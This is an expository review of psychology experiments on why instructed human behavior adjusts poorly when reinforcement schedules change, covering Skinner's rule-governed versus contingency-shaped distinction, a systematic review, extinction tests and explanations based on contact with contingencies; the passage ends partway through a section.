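# Why instructed behavior resists changes in reinforcement: the competing explanations

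## What does it mean for instructions to make behavior insensitive to reinforcement?

In behavioral psychology, reinforcement is the process by which rewarding consequences make behavior more likely. A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often. People learn a good deal this way too, but instructions can teach them the same behavior more quickly. When the conditions for earning a reward change, people who learned by trial and error tend to adjust, while people who were instructed often keep following the instructions, even when behaving differently would now earn them more.

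Psychologists call instructed behavior insensitive when it does not change after the conditions for reward change. The term describes only this lack of change, and the person may still care about the reward and be working hard for it. Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020) use the definition "an insensitivity of behavior to other contingencies due to rule-following" in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, a systematic review of experiments with adults. This definition includes a cause as well as an observation. Researchers can see that a person has not adjusted, but to establish that the instruction is the reason, they need a comparison with people who never received it.

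### Contingencies and schedules

A contingency is the rule by which a consequence depends on behavior. If every tenth press of a button earns a point, that rule is the contingency, whether or not the person pressing knows about it. A schedule of reinforcement is a contingency that determines which responses earn a reward, by number, time or spacing. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) is the standard catalogue of schedules, based mainly on work with pigeons pecking at a key for food. Ferster and Skinner noted that one can define a schedule without reference to its effect on behavior, since it is an arrangement of timers, counters and relays. It takes an experiment to find out how an animal or a person behaves under that arrangement.

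| Term | Which presses earn a point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The last of a set number of presses | Every tenth press |
| Variable ratio | The last of a number that varies around an average | The 4th press, then the 17th after that, then the 9th |
| Fixed interval | The first press after a set time since the last point | The first press once 30 seconds have passed |
| Variable interval | The first press after a time that varies around an average | The first press after 12 seconds, then after 50, then after 28 |
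| Low-rate requirement (DRL) | Only a press that follows a pause of a set length | A press counts only if four seconds have passed since the previous one |
| Extinction | None | The points stop, and pressing usually dwindles |

DRL stands for differential reinforcement of low rates. Experimenters often add a DRL requirement to another schedule, so that a press must both follow a long enough pause and satisfy, for example, a ratio. Pressing too soon has no effect on an interval schedule, but under a DRL requirement it restarts the pause, so someone who presses quickly without a break earns nothing.

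Pressing faster increases earnings much more on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule. On a variable-ratio schedule that averages 20 presses per point, a person who presses once a second earns about three points a minute, and doubling the speed doubles the earnings. On a variable-interval schedule that averages 20 seconds, the same person also earns about three points a minute, but pressing twice as fast adds almost nothing because points become available only as time passes. Slowing to one press every ten seconds still earns more than two points a minute on the interval schedule, compared with roughly one point every three minutes on the ratio schedule. Waiting also has a slight advantage on an interval schedule, since the longer the pause, the better the chance that the next press will earn a point. Someone whose pressing follows the contingency should therefore press faster on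 a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, and most of the experiments on instructions rely on differences of this kind.

All of this assumes that the person is already pressing the button. An experimenter can teach the press without instructions by shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behavior. The experimenter might first give a point when a volunteer's hand moves toward the button, then only when the hand touches it, and finally only for a full press. Shaping is the usual method with animals, which cannot follow instructions. With human volunteers, most experimenters have preferred to say "press the button," which takes a few seconds.

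### The blacksmith and the apprentice

Skinner (1969), in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, argued that how a person came to press a button matters, even when the pressing is the same. He gave the example of a blacksmith, who learns to work the bellows from the effect of each stroke on the bed of coals. Full strokes with a swift opening and a slow, steady close work best. Apprentices once learned a rhyme describing this, which begins "Up high, down low, / Up quick, down slow." An apprentice who recites it can pump correctly without the long practice, even when the fire is out of sight.

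Skinner called the blacksmith's pumping contingency-shaped and the apprentice's rule-governed. He used "rule" broadly, for maxims, laws, maps and directions. He also counted demonstrations, because a model to imitate specifies the form of the response just as words do. Most of the later literature uses "rule" and "instruction" interchangeably.

The two workers' strokes may look alike, but they are controlled by different things, and a change in conditions would show this. Suppose that new bellows work best with short strokes. The blacksmith sees the coals fade and shortens the stroke. The apprentice has only the rhyme, which still prescribes full strokes. Skinner remarked in a parenthesis that when contingencies change and rules do not, the rules may be "troublesome rather than helpful."

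An apprentice who ignores the fire may still respond to other consequences. Skinner held that people follow rules because doing so has been rewarded in the past. Following advice is rewarded by its natural results, whereas commands work because the person giving them arranges a reward or a punishment. An apprentice may pump by the rhyme to please the master, and may watch the master's face closely while ignoring the coals. Insensitivity is therefore always to a particular contingency, here the one between pumping and the fire.

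Behavior can also shift from being controlled by a rule to being controlled by its results without looking any different. In another of Skinner's examples, a man avoids putting off his work because a proverb condemns procrastination. In time he finds that finishing early spares him trouble, and from then on he does it for that reason. Skinner saw the same difficulty in laboratory work. Volunteers who have been told how to operate the equipment may behave much like volunteers who learned by using it, but the two kinds of behavior "will not necessarily change in the same way" when something else changes.

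### The standard test

Experimenters can find out what controls a behavior by changing the conditions and seeing whether the behavior changes. In the standard test, the experimenter establishes the same behavior in two groups, by instruction in one and by shaping in the other. Both groups work under the same reinforcement schedule for a while, and then the experimenter changes it without notice and sees which group adjusts. If only the shaped group adjusts, the instruction is the likely reason the other group did not, provided that the groups differed in no other relevant way. Kissi and colleagues say the experiments they compared never checked for such differences.

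Many later experiments replace shaping with trial and error. In a simple illustration from Kissi and colleagues, two groups earn points by pressing a computer's spacebar rapidly whenever a green square appears. The experimenter tells one group beforehand that rapid pressing earns points, while the other group has to find this out. Halfway through, slow pressing starts to earn points instead. The insensitivity effect would be that the instructed group earns fewer points than the other group after the change, even though the instruction was accurate when given.

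The unannounced change is essential because a volunteer who presses slowly under a low-rate requirement might be responding to the requirement or just following instructions. Experimenters can tell which only when slow pressing is no longer necessary.

### Ratio and interval partners

Experimenters had reason to suspect instructions before anyone ran such a comparison. On fixed-interval schedules, animals of many species pause after each reward and speed up as the next one comes due, but many human volunteers press at a high, steady rate. Shimoff and Matthews (1980), in *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*, a report for the US Army, cite a 1969 paper by Weiner in which volunteers kept pressing at the same rate when a ratio schedule of 40 presses was replaced by intervals of between ten seconds and ten minutes. Such findings could mean that the principles of animal learning do not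 apply to people, but the methods also differed, since the animals had learned by shaping and the people had usually received instructions.

*Uninstructed human responding* (Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues, 1977) addressed the difference in method by shaping people too. Each volunteer, a college student, sat at a telegraph key and a separate button. Some key presses turned on a light, and pressing the button while it was lit earned a point that the student could later exchange for money. The written instructions explained the button but did not mention the key. The experimenters established key pressing by shaping.

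The students worked in pairs, in separate rooms. One student earned rewards for key presses on a variable-ratio schedule. The partner worked on a variable-interval schedule whose intervals matched the times between the first student's rewards, an arrangement called yoking. If the ratio student earned rewards 12, 30 and 9 seconds apart, each one also made a reward available to the partner, whose next press produced it. The two students thus received nearly the same number of rewards at nearly the same times.

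Yoking matched the frequency and timing of rewards across the two schedules. Without it, a student who pressed quickly on a ratio schedule would also collect rewards more often, and any difference between the schedules might reflect the frequency of reward. With yoking, the remaining difference was the contingency, because faster pressing brought rewards sooner for the ratio student and made almost no difference for the interval student.

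Students whose key pressing was shaped behaved much as animals do, with those on the ratio schedule pressing faster than their partners on the interval schedule. In some pairs the effect appeared so quickly that when the experimenters swapped the schedules, the order of the students' rates reversed within a single session. In other pairs, where an experimenter had demonstrated the key press at the start without spoken instruction, the difference between the schedules no longer appeared reliably. In Shimoff and Matthews's later account, instructed students pressed at high rates on both schedules. Those on the interval schedule gained nothing appreciable by pressing fast, so their insensitivity took extra effort but lost them hardly any money.

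It is striking that so slight an instruction as demonstrating a single key press had an effect, but other parts of the procedure also mattered. Matthews and colleagues failed to obtain the difference reliably when points arrived automatically and the student did not have to press the button to collect them. Having to collect a reward may make its arrival harder to overlook, much as a pigeon has to stop pecking to eat. Miller, Raia and colleagues (2000), in *Interaction of Procedural Factors in Human Performance on Yoked Schedules*, later varied these features together in a video game in which adults destroyed targets with a joystick. Behavior followed the schedules most closely when the players learned by shaping, received minimal instructions and had to deposit a coin in a bank after each reward. Changing these features affected the interval players more than the ratio players. Instruction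 therefore seems to be one of several influences on human sensitivity, with a greater effect where the schedule gives little reason to press at one speed over another.

### When insensitivity costs money

Yoking compares different people on different schedules. Shimoff and Matthews used the more direct form of the test, in which the schedule changes for the same person, and in one experiment they made failing to adjust expensive. Fourteen students pressed a telegraph key for points worth one cent each. Six learned by shaping. The other eight watched an experimenter make two or three presses about four seconds apart, and read: "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work." This was accurate at first, because a press counted only if it followed a four-second pause. Each press that counted had a one-in-four chance of earning a point.

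Partway through a later session, usually the second, the required pause fell from four seconds to one. Students who kept to the old pace still earned just under four cents a minute, but they could earn about fifteen by speeding up to one press a second. Four of the six shaped students sped up substantially within ten minutes, and the other two did not do so even in the following session. Five of the eight instructed students never sped up, and the other three took longer to do so than the four shaped students had.

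The experiment had too few students to establish the size of the effect. The difference was also one of degree, since some shaped students failed to adjust and some instructed students eventually did. Two details of the procedure matter for explaining the result. First, the written instruction never became strictly false, because pressing more than once a second still earned no points, but it became a poor guide to how slowly students needed to press. Second, a student who kept pressing every four seconds would have seen no change, because points kept coming at the old rate. Only pressing faster could have revealed that faster presses now earned points.

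### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why an instructed student might keep to the old pace. One is that the change is hard to detect because instructions make behavior so uniform that the student never makes contact with the new contingency, that is, never behaves in a way that would produce its consequences.

Insensitivity can also mean that instructions weaken the control consequences have over behavior, so that a person may experience the new consequences and still not change. Shimoff and Matthews took a strong view of this kind when they called insensitivity "a defining property of instructional control."

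From childhood, people are rewarded for doing as they are told and punished for disobeying. According to the compliance-history explanation, this may keep them following an instruction after doing so is no longer reinforced.

According to the social-demand explanation, the insensitivity comes from the laboratory setting. A volunteer may suspect that pressing faster would earn more reinforcement and still press slowly, because the experimenter seems to want that.

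These explanations can all be true at once. A student might start pressing slowly out of a long habit of following instructions, keep that pace because the experimenter asked for it, and so never press quickly enough to discover that the schedule has changed.

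## How good is the evidence that instructions cause the insensitivity?

All four explanations assume that instructions make people slower to adjust. The evidence comes from several decades of mostly small experiments, which used different tasks and measured adjustment in different ways. Kissi and colleagues systematically reviewed these experiments and concluded that the evidence was only preliminary.

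### Eleven results in the same direction

Kissi and colleagues searched four databases in 2017, asked experts for anything they had missed, and found 1,464 records. They kept only peer-reviewed articles in English that reported experiments on adults with at least ten people in each condition. Participants also had to start with an accurate rule that a later change made inaccurate. Twenty-one experiments qualified. Twenty of them addressed whether the effect exists in ordinary adults, and 11 of those 20 included a comparison group that received no instructions about how to earn points. In all 11, instructed people were more likely than uninstructed people to keep doing what had earned points before the change.

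Most of the 21 experiments used tasks in which the correct response depends on what is on the screen. One example is a matching-to-sample task that Kissi and other co-authors published in 2018. The sample, a row of three identical symbols such as TTT, appeared above three other images, such as TT%, T%% and %%%. At first, participants earned points by choosing the image most like the sample. Later, without notice, they earned points only by choosing the image least like it. This change was harsher than the one in Shimoff and Matthews's slow-pressing experiment, because the old choice now earned nothing, whereas the old pace in that experiment kept earning points at the old rate.

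Some of the articles did not report the figures needed to calculate effect sizes, so Kissi and colleagues counted votes instead. Each experiment with an uninstructed group received one vote, positive if the result went in the predicted direction and negative if it went the other way. If instructions made no difference and each experiment were equally likely to go either way, 11 positive votes out of 11 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. A vote count can therefore show that a run of results is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, because an experiment in which instructed people took a few trials longer to adjust counts the same as one in which they never adjusted.

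The counting method also favored votes for insensitivity. The reviewers counted people as still following the old rule if their responses matched it on at least a few trials, but as following the new contingency only if their responses always matched it. Someone who made a few old responses while learning the new pattern could therefore count as insensitive.

Kissi and colleagues were surprised that the vote was unanimous. Journals prefer positive results, so some failures to find the effect may never have been published. To estimate the effect's size, the reviewers pooled the six experiments that reported enough statistics, with 377 people in all. Instructed people adjusted worse than uninstructed people by 0.76 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.12. If scores follow a bell curve, the average instructed person adjusted worse than about 78% of uninstructed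 people. An effect this large would appear in the expected direction nearly every time, even with only 15 people in each group, so the vote could be unanimous without any failures being missing. But if journals did reject weak results, the estimate of 0.76 is too high, and six experiments give little chance of detecting this.

The requirement of ten people per condition removed 41 articles, more than twice the 18 that remained. The requirement was reasonable, because results from very small groups depend heavily on who is in them. But it excluded much of the older work that the idea of insensitivity is based on. Shimoff and Matthews's slow-pressing experiment, for example, would have been too small to qualify. Kissi and colleagues acknowledge that they also had to discard single-subject experiments, in which the experimenter follows each person closely through several changes of condition.

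### Rules that people make for themselves

A more basic problem, according to Kissi and colleagues, is that none of the 11 experiments checked whether the people who received no instructions had made up similar rules of their own. A volunteer who finds that rapid pressing earns points may think "fast presses work," and then follow that rule much as an instructed volunteer follows the experimenter's. The experimenter would count this person as having learned from consequences alone.

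In an early study, Shimoff and Matthews had students write down their guesses about the contingencies. Accurate guesses usually came before the students' pressing began to fit the schedules, which suggests that many students worked out the contingency in words first. But students often kept pressing in ways that did not fit the schedule even after they had described it correctly.

Experimenters can also supply part of a rule without meaning to. *Human performance on random ratio and random interval schedules* (Bradshaw, Freegard and Reed, 2015) compared students who received accurate instructions about how fast to press with students who received minimal instructions. But before the task, everyone read that it might be a good idea to press quickly at some times and slowly at others. The minimally instructed students still had to discover when to press quickly and when to press slowly, but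 they already knew what sort of pattern to look for.

In *Rule-based insensitivity to contingencies according to self-reported generalized pliance/tracking*, Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz (2026) gave ninety volunteers a matching-to-sample task and asked them afterwards how they had understood it. One group received only general instructions, and the other also received explicit criteria for responding correctly. As in earlier experiments, the group with explicit criteria adjusted less when the contingencies changed. But about a third of the people with only general instructions believed that they had response criteria too, and they behaved much like the explicitly instructed group.

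These people reported their beliefs at the end, after the contingencies had changed. Some of them may have failed to adjust for other reasons and then concluded that they must have been following a rule. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz measured the belief but did not manipulate it, so their result cannot show whether the belief or the failure to adjust came first.

If the belief did make people slower to adjust, and a third of the uninstructed people in the earlier experiments held it, the comparison groups would have mixed people who had a rule with people who did not. The measured difference would then be only about two-thirds of the difference between people with a rule and people without one, so the experiments would have been right about the direction of the effect but underestimated how much a rule interferes with adjustment. Rules people make for themselves may also be easier to give up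 than rules from an experimenter, in which case the source of the rule would matter as well.

Kissi and colleagues noticed that instructed people rarely followed the rule every time. They sometimes responded in ways it did not specify, either by mistake or to explore what else might work. An experiment that compares instructed and uninstructed groups may therefore be comparing people who rely more on the experimenter's rule with people who rely more on their own rules, while consequences influence everyone to some extent.

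Such experiments can still show that telling people how to earn a reward makes them slower to adjust when reinforcement changes, because the experimenter varies whether people are told. It is harder to establish whether rule-governed behavior is less sensitive to such changes than contingency-shaped behavior, in Skinner's sense of those terms. The experimenter would have to know who was following a rule, even among people who weren't given one.

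### Comparing people with themselves

Experimenters also disagree about what counts as sensitivity, and Kissi and colleagues found no accepted measure of it. Most experimenters seem to have assumed that behavior is sensitive if it fits the contingency in force and insensitive otherwise. By that standard, a student who presses at the same slow rate on every schedule is sensitive under a low-rate requirement but insensitive on a ratio schedule.

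In *Making Sense of Sensitivity in the Human-Operant Literature*, Madden, Chase and Joyce (1998) proposed a stricter meaning of sensitivity. They argued that it is another word for experimental control, so the best way to demonstrate it is to compare the same person's behavior under different schedules. If a student speeds up when a ratio schedule begins, slows down when an interval schedule replaces it, and speeds up again when the ratio schedule returns, the schedule is very likely the cause. Comparing two people is less direct because they may differ in many other ways, and comparing a person with a pigeon is even less direct.

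Madden and colleagues disputed the view that different processes control human and animal behavior. They argued that differences in procedure might explain why humans and animals respond differently to reinforcement schedules, even when each experimenter had compared schedules within the same subject.

One such difference is the effort of responding. An animal has to work for each response, but tapping a space bar takes a person almost no effort, so people have little reason to slow down when fast tapping earns no more. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore deducted a point for every press, because earlier work had found that a small penalty makes human performance more like that of animals. *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, a reanalysis of data from 25 studies, found that people's choices between alternatives often departed from what the rates of reward predicted, but that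 differences in method contributed heavily to the apparent gap between people and animals.

An experimenter still needs an uninstructed group to find out what instructions do. The sensible course is to measure how much each person changes and then compare the changes across groups. Individual records also show differences that are lost in an average. If an instructed group's average pressing falls by half, everyone may have slowed down, or half the group may have stopped while the rest carried on as before. The review is little help here because its size requirement favored experiments that compare group averages, and it left out the single-subject experiments best suited to showing control in the way Madden and colleagues recommend.

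### Pressing that only looks sensitive

A person whose pressing changes with the schedule may still be following a rule. In *Human Operant Performance*, Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986) gave students two buttons that occasionally produced points worth money. One button worked on a ratio schedule and the other on an interval schedule, and the two alternated (a multiple schedule). The students periodically stopped pressing and completed sentences describing the schedules, earning points for accurate guesses.

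The experimenters repeatedly swapped the schedules between the buttons. The students consistently pressed faster on whichever button had the ratio schedule, and kept doing so after the experimenters stopped giving feedback on their guesses. By the within-person standard, their pressing was sensitive to the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

Shimoff and colleagues then put both buttons on interval schedules. Two students pressed slowly on both, as they would if the schedules controlled their pressing. But when the experimenters withheld points for the first few presses on a button, these students pressed that button quickly, although it was still on an interval schedule. They had probably been using the first few presses to identify the schedule, taking an early point to mean "interval, go slowly" and no early point to mean "ratio, go fast." A third student pressed faster on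 the interval schedule that gave points less often, which is the reverse of what animals usually do.

Shimoff and colleagues concluded that the students' pressing was plausibly rule-governed, and they called this kind of performance pseudosensitivity. The students changed speed depending on whether points arrived early, but the points seem to have served as a cue for which rule to apply rather than directly strengthening a particular rate of pressing.

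The evidence comes from three students, and earning points for accurate guesses may have encouraged them to put the schedules into words. It is therefore hard to say how common pseudosensitivity is when nobody asks for guesses. Still, the result makes the standard test harder to interpret, because a shaped student who speeds up after a change may be responding directly to the new contingency, or may have noticed a difference and switched to another rule.

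### The extinction test

Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, tried to tell these possibilities apart by stopping the points altogether. Fifty-five college students worked on a multiple schedule in which every 18th press earned points in one part, and only a press after a six-second pause earned points in the other. The best strategy was to press quickly in the first part and slowly in the second. Some students received no advice about speed. Others read instructions to press rapidly, to press slowly, or to do each at the appropriate time. After two 32-minute sessions, the experimenters ran an extinction session.

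As in the standard test, a student whose pressing depended on the points should slow down when the points stop, while one who was following the instructions may keep pressing.

Students whose pressing had not differed between the two parts of the schedule changed little in extinction. Most of those who had found the right pattern without accurate instructions slowed down a great deal. Students who had shown the same pattern after reading accurate instructions were much less consistent, and many kept pressing. Because these students had earned points by pressing at the right speeds for two sessions, Hayes and colleagues concluded that rule-governed behavior may look sensitive to the schedule, and meet the same consequences, without becoming sensitive to them.

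Later accounts sometimes make the result sound more clear-cut than it was. Chen and Reed (2023) write in *Effect of instructions on the micro-structure of human schedule performance* that the instructed students showed little reduction in responding. But Haas (1991), a co-author of the original experiment, wrote in the dissertation *The effects of verbal consequences for rule-following on sensitivity to programmed contingencies* that half of the instructed students slowed down substantially when the ratio schedule changed to extinction.

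Comparing only the students who had been pressing correctly is also a problem. Bradshaw and colleagues report that 15 of the 16 accurately instructed students had been doing so, but only 6 of the 10 with minimal instructions. Those six had all discovered the pattern for themselves. The accurately instructed group probably included some students who would never have discovered it, and who might have been slow to notice extinction whatever they were told.

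The result looks less impressive when the whole groups are compared. If most of the six discoverers slowed down and the other four students did not, about half of the minimally instructed students adjusted to extinction, which is roughly the proportion in the accurately instructed group. The experiment is still good evidence that similar pressing can have different causes, which is what Hayes and colleagues wanted to know. It is weaker evidence that accurate instructions made students less likely to adjust, though Kissi and colleagues counted it among their 11 positive votes.

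Later extinction tests have not settled the matter. In one experiment by Bradshaw and colleagues, 33 students worked for points on alternating ratio and interval schedules until the points stopped. On the ratio schedule, students given minimal instructions then pressed at an average of 84% of their earlier rate, compared with 55% for students given accurate instructions. The scores varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. The analysis covered only 12 minutes of extinction, and neither group's average fell below its earlier level on the interval schedule, so the test may have been too short to reveal much.

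Chen and Reed ran a larger test with 99 students and a longer period of extinction. On the ratio part, pressing declined more among students given minimal instructions than among those given accurate ones, as Hayes and colleagues would have predicted. It also declined more among students told to go slowly, so different instructions had different effects.

Chen and Reed point out that the larger declines came from faster pressing at the start of extinction, not slower pressing at the end. A burst of responding is common when rewards stop. The minimally instructed students changed more, and in that sense were more sensitive, but they ended up pressing no less than the others. On the interval part, instructions made no difference to extinction.

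### The claim that needs explaining

The best-supported claim is that people who learn from an accurate instruction how to earn a reward tend to adjust less well to a later change than people who had to find out for themselves. The 11 experiments in the review and the newer one by Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz all support this. The claim is about the effect of giving instructions, so it does not depend on the uninstructed people having had no rules of their own. Nearly all the evidence comes from convenience samples, largely students, doing short tasks for points, and the true effect may well be smaller than the pooled estimate.

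This evidence doesn't support some stronger claims. Clinical psychologists have suggested that rigid rule-following underlies depression, addiction and other problems, but Kissi and colleagues found only one eligible experiment on the question, and it had no uninstructed group. Shimoff and Matthews overstated the case by making insensitivity a defining property of instructional control, since some of their own instructed students eventually adjusted.

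The four explanations therefore have to account for a difference in degree. They must explain why instructions make people less likely to adjust, and why some instructed people adjust anyway while some uninstructed people do not. They also can't assume that people who adjust have stopped following rules, because Shimoff and colleagues found that a person can adjust by following a different rule.

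## Do people persist because the change in schedule is hard to detect?

The standard test does not announce the change in schedule, so volunteers can learn of it only from what happens when they respond. Instructed people may keep to the old behavior because they never find out that another behavior would now work better. Following the instruction may keep them from ever encountering the new contingency. Or they may encounter it, but the consequences may be too similar to the old ones for them to notice the change, a problem psychologists call poor discriminability.

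People may persist because they never encounter the consequences of behaving differently under the new schedule. If so, they should adjust once something makes them vary what they do. But if the consequences are too similar to tell apart, varying will not be enough, and people should adjust only where the difference in earnings is large.

### Behavior that never meets the change

People can have almost no contact with a change in schedule, as happened to any student who kept to the old pace in the slow-pressing experiment by Shimoff and Matthews. Such a student would occasionally have pressed after two or three seconds instead of four, but an early press was weak evidence of the change. It earned nothing before the change and had a one-in-four chance of earning a point afterward, so three in four early presses still earned nothing. A student would have needed about eight early presses to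 have a 90% chance of earning at least one point from them. The student would then have had to connect that point with the shorter pause, even though points also arrived unpredictably after well-timed presses.

Shimoff and Matthews thought that instructed people who make contact with a contingency will probably become sensitive to it eventually, but that instructions preventing contact may leave behavior permanently insensitive. Writing for the US Army, they recommended that training bring trainees into contact with the natural results of their actions wherever they will later have to adapt. They thought lack of contact was only part of the explanation, because some instructed students persisted after making contact.

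The same problem arises in research on how people judge their control over events. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* gives the example of a person who has 20 opportunities to act and takes 18 of them, which leaves two occasions to see what happens without the action. Someone who acts every time cannot tell whether acting makes a difference. The psychologist Matute has used this point to reinterpret the finding that depressed people judge their control more realistically than others do. Depressed people may respond less often, and so see more of what happens when they do nothing.

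An instruction can restrict a person's experience in a similar way. In *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding* (Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues, 1986), students worked on a schedule that alternated between requiring 18 presses and requiring a six-second pause. A student who followed the instruction "Go Fast" throughout had little chance to learn what waiting would earn.

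On this account, instructions matter because they make behavior uniform. Students whose pressing was shaped have recently tried many ways of pressing, most of which failed, and some of that variety may remain when the schedule changes. Instructed students press the right way from the start and have no reason to try other ways. If this account is right, any other method that makes behavior equally uniform should make people equally slow to adjust, even without instructions.

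### Getting people to vary

Joyce and Chase (1990), in *Effects of Response Variability on the Sensitivity of Rule-Governed Behavior*, tested this prediction. College students pressed a button for points exchangeable for money, and every 40th press earned a point. Two groups received complete instructions, which included the sentence "press the button 40 times for each point." Two other groups received incomplete instructions that left out this pattern. The experimenters changed the schedule early for one group of each kind. For the other two, they waited until pressing was stable.

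| Instructions | When the schedule changed | Pressing at the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Early | Little variation | Insensitive |
| Complete | After pressing became stable | Little variation | Insensitive |
| Incomplete | Early | More variation | Sensitive in four of six cases |
| Incomplete | After pressing became stable | Little variation | Insensitive |

The students in the last row had not been told to press 40 times, yet once they had settled into a routine they were as insensitive to the change as the students with complete instructions. Practice eventually produced the same uniform pressing that instruction produced immediately. In a standard test, an experimenter who changes the schedule early could therefore find a large difference between the groups, while one who waits until everyone's pressing is stable could find none.

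The first experiment shows only that variation and sensitivity were correlated. In a second experiment, Joyce and Chase tried to produce variation. Six students, some given complete instructions and some incomplete ones, reached stable pressing and then failed to adjust to a change in the schedule. Joyce and Chase then told the students that variable responding would work best. Five of the six began to vary their pressing more, and all six adjusted.

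This is good evidence that instructed people can recover their sensitivity quickly, but it is less clear why these students did. They had already spent time on the changed schedule, so longer exposure may have helped, and one of them adjusted without pressing more variably. Besides increasing variation, the experimenter's new instruction told the students that a different pattern would earn points and gave them permission to change. Students who had suspected a change but held back to please the experimenter would have responded in the same way. To separate contact from permission, an experimenter could have students press in time with an irregular beat for a few minutes, supposedly to check the equipment, without mentioning points. If they adjusted afterwards, contact would be the more likely reason.

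### Giving people a variety of instructions

Instructions need not make behavior uniform if people receive several different ones. LeFrancois, Chase and Joyce (1988) gave one group of students accurate descriptions of several schedules, which they worked on in turn. The schedules included a variable-interval schedule, a fixed-ratio schedule and a fixed-time schedule, on which rewards arrive after a set time whether or not the person responds. Half of this group also worked under a low-rate requirement. Other students worked on only one schedule, either variable-ratio or variable-interval, with or without a description of it. All the students then moved to a fixed-interval schedule that was not described to them.

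Only the students with varied training slowed down. Those trained on a single schedule kept pressing at their old rates, whether or not they had received a description. Joyce and Chase's experiment likewise found that people with narrow experience were insensitive with or without instructions. However, students who had received a description of the variable-interval schedule were already pressing slowly, which also suits a fixed interval, so they had little to adjust and their persistence was not a failure.

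Baumann, Abreu-Rodrigues and Souza (2009), in *Rules and Self-Rules*, pointed out that this experiment lacked a group with varied schedules but no descriptions. Without one, the benefit might have come from variety in the instructions, the schedules or the pressing speeds that the students had practiced. They ran four experiments to find out which.

In the first study, 27 Brazilian students pressed two keys to move a square down a pyramid on a screen. Eight moves earned a point, and points improved the chance of winning a cash prize. The "varied" students trained on interval, fixed-time and ratio schedules, while the "specific" students trained only on ratio schedules of 5 and 15 presses. Within each kind of training, some students repeatedly chose, from a short list, the statement that best described how to move the square. Others read the statements that a matched student had chosen, and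 a control group did neither. All the students then worked on a fixed-interval schedule of 15 seconds.

Across the experiments, students who worked with rules adjusted more to the change in schedule after varied training than after specific training, whether they had chosen the rules themselves or received them from someone else. Students without rules fell in between, so a single kind of rule left people less sensitive to the change than no rule, while several kinds left them more sensitive.

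In Baumann and colleagues' third experiment, the varied students again trained on three types of schedule, but all three were ratio schedules, on which faster pressing always brings reinforcement sooner. These students pressed quickly on all three and later adjusted no better than students with specific training. The benefit of varied training seems to require practice in behaving differently on different schedules, as the contact version predicts.

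What students practiced may also matter. Those who had trained on the fixed-time schedule had seen the square move by itself, so they had seen that waiting can work, unlike students trained only on ratio schedules. Someone who pressed three times a second on the ratio of 15 would have moved the square every five seconds, and after the change the same pressing moved it only every fifteen, which is easy to notice. But to discover that most of the pressing had become unnecessary, the student would have had to stop for a while, and on a ratio schedule stopping delays the next movement.

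### What faster pressing earns

Slowing down on the fixed interval saved the students in Baumann and colleagues' study some effort but earned them nothing more. The second version of the explanation starts from cases like this, where people can change their behavior and see little difference in the results.

Shimoff and Matthews ran a companion to their slow-pressing experiment in which points became available at random intervals averaging 15 seconds. Suppose a student in such an experiment presses about once every four seconds, and the pause requirement then disappears. The student now collects each point with the first press after it becomes available. If the presses come at irregular moments, the average wait for that press equals the mean gap between presses, so each point takes about 15 + 4 = 19 seconds. If the student speeds up to two presses a second, the gap shrinks to half a second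 and each point takes about 15.5 seconds. Earnings rise from about 3.2 to 3.9 points a minute, an increase of 23% for eight times as much pressing. With perfectly even pressing, the average wait is only about half a gap, and the increase is about 12%.

On the ratio schedule, one press in four produces a reinforcer, so a student who speeds up from one press every four seconds to one every second earns reinforcers four times as often.

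| Schedule | Change in pressing | Extra presses a minute | Extra points a minute | Extra presses per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval averaging 15 seconds | From one every four seconds to two a second | 105 | 0.7 | About 147 |
| Ratio paying one press in four | From one every four seconds to one a second | 45 | 11.25 | 4 |

A student on the interval schedule might reasonably decide that 147 presses are too many for one cent, but would first have to notice the difference in earnings between slow and fast pressing. Chance makes that difficult. Over one minute of each, the expected difference is less than one point, while chance typically shifts the result by two or three. Even after twelve minutes of each, slow pressing would earn at least as much as fast pressing about one time in six. On the ratio schedule, one minute of each is enough, because the expected difference is eleven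 points and chance typically shifts the result by only about four.

Detecting the change also depends heavily on how much a student's rate of pressing varies. If a student presses evenly every four seconds, about 23% of presses are reinforced on the interval schedule and 25% on the ratio schedule. Telling these percentages apart would take thousands of presses, or several hours at that pace. Pressing faster increases the rate of reinforcement much more on the ratio schedule than on the interval schedule, but a student who keeps a steady pace could move from one to the other without noticing.

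Students could also detect the change from how pausing affects reinforcement. On the interval schedule, a press that follows a 30-second pause is reinforced about 86% of the time, and one that follows half a second after another is reinforced about 3% of the time. On the ratio schedule, both are reinforced 25% of the time. A student who presses at uneven intervals could discover this pattern well before noticing any difference in total earnings. The students who Shimoff and colleagues found were using the first few presses to identify the schedule probably relied on a similar clue. The calculation shows how hard the change is to detect from earnings alone, and a person who knows what to look for may do much better.

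Poor discriminability can also explain why anyone might fail to adjust on an interval schedule, but it cannot by itself explain why instructed people fail more often, because the arithmetic is the same for both groups. *Sensitivity and Strength* (Podlesnik and Chase, 2006) summarizes a 1981 study in which Shimoff, Catania and Matthews removed a pause requirement from interval and ratio schedules. Uninstructed students adjusted in 10 of 13 cases and instructed students in 8 of 20. To account for this gap, the explanation has to add that instructed people sample fewer alternatives, which is the contact version.

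Poor discriminability helps more to explain why people so often fail to behave like laboratory animals. Hayes, Dixon and colleagues (1997), in *Deviations from Animal Standards in Human Schedule Performances Through Self-Generated Verbal Behavior*, gave three rats about as little experience of each schedule as they gave 15 students. Each schedule had three parts, and the participants earned 15 rewards in each part before moving on to another schedule. All of the rats and most of the students failed to show the expected differences in response rate between the parts.

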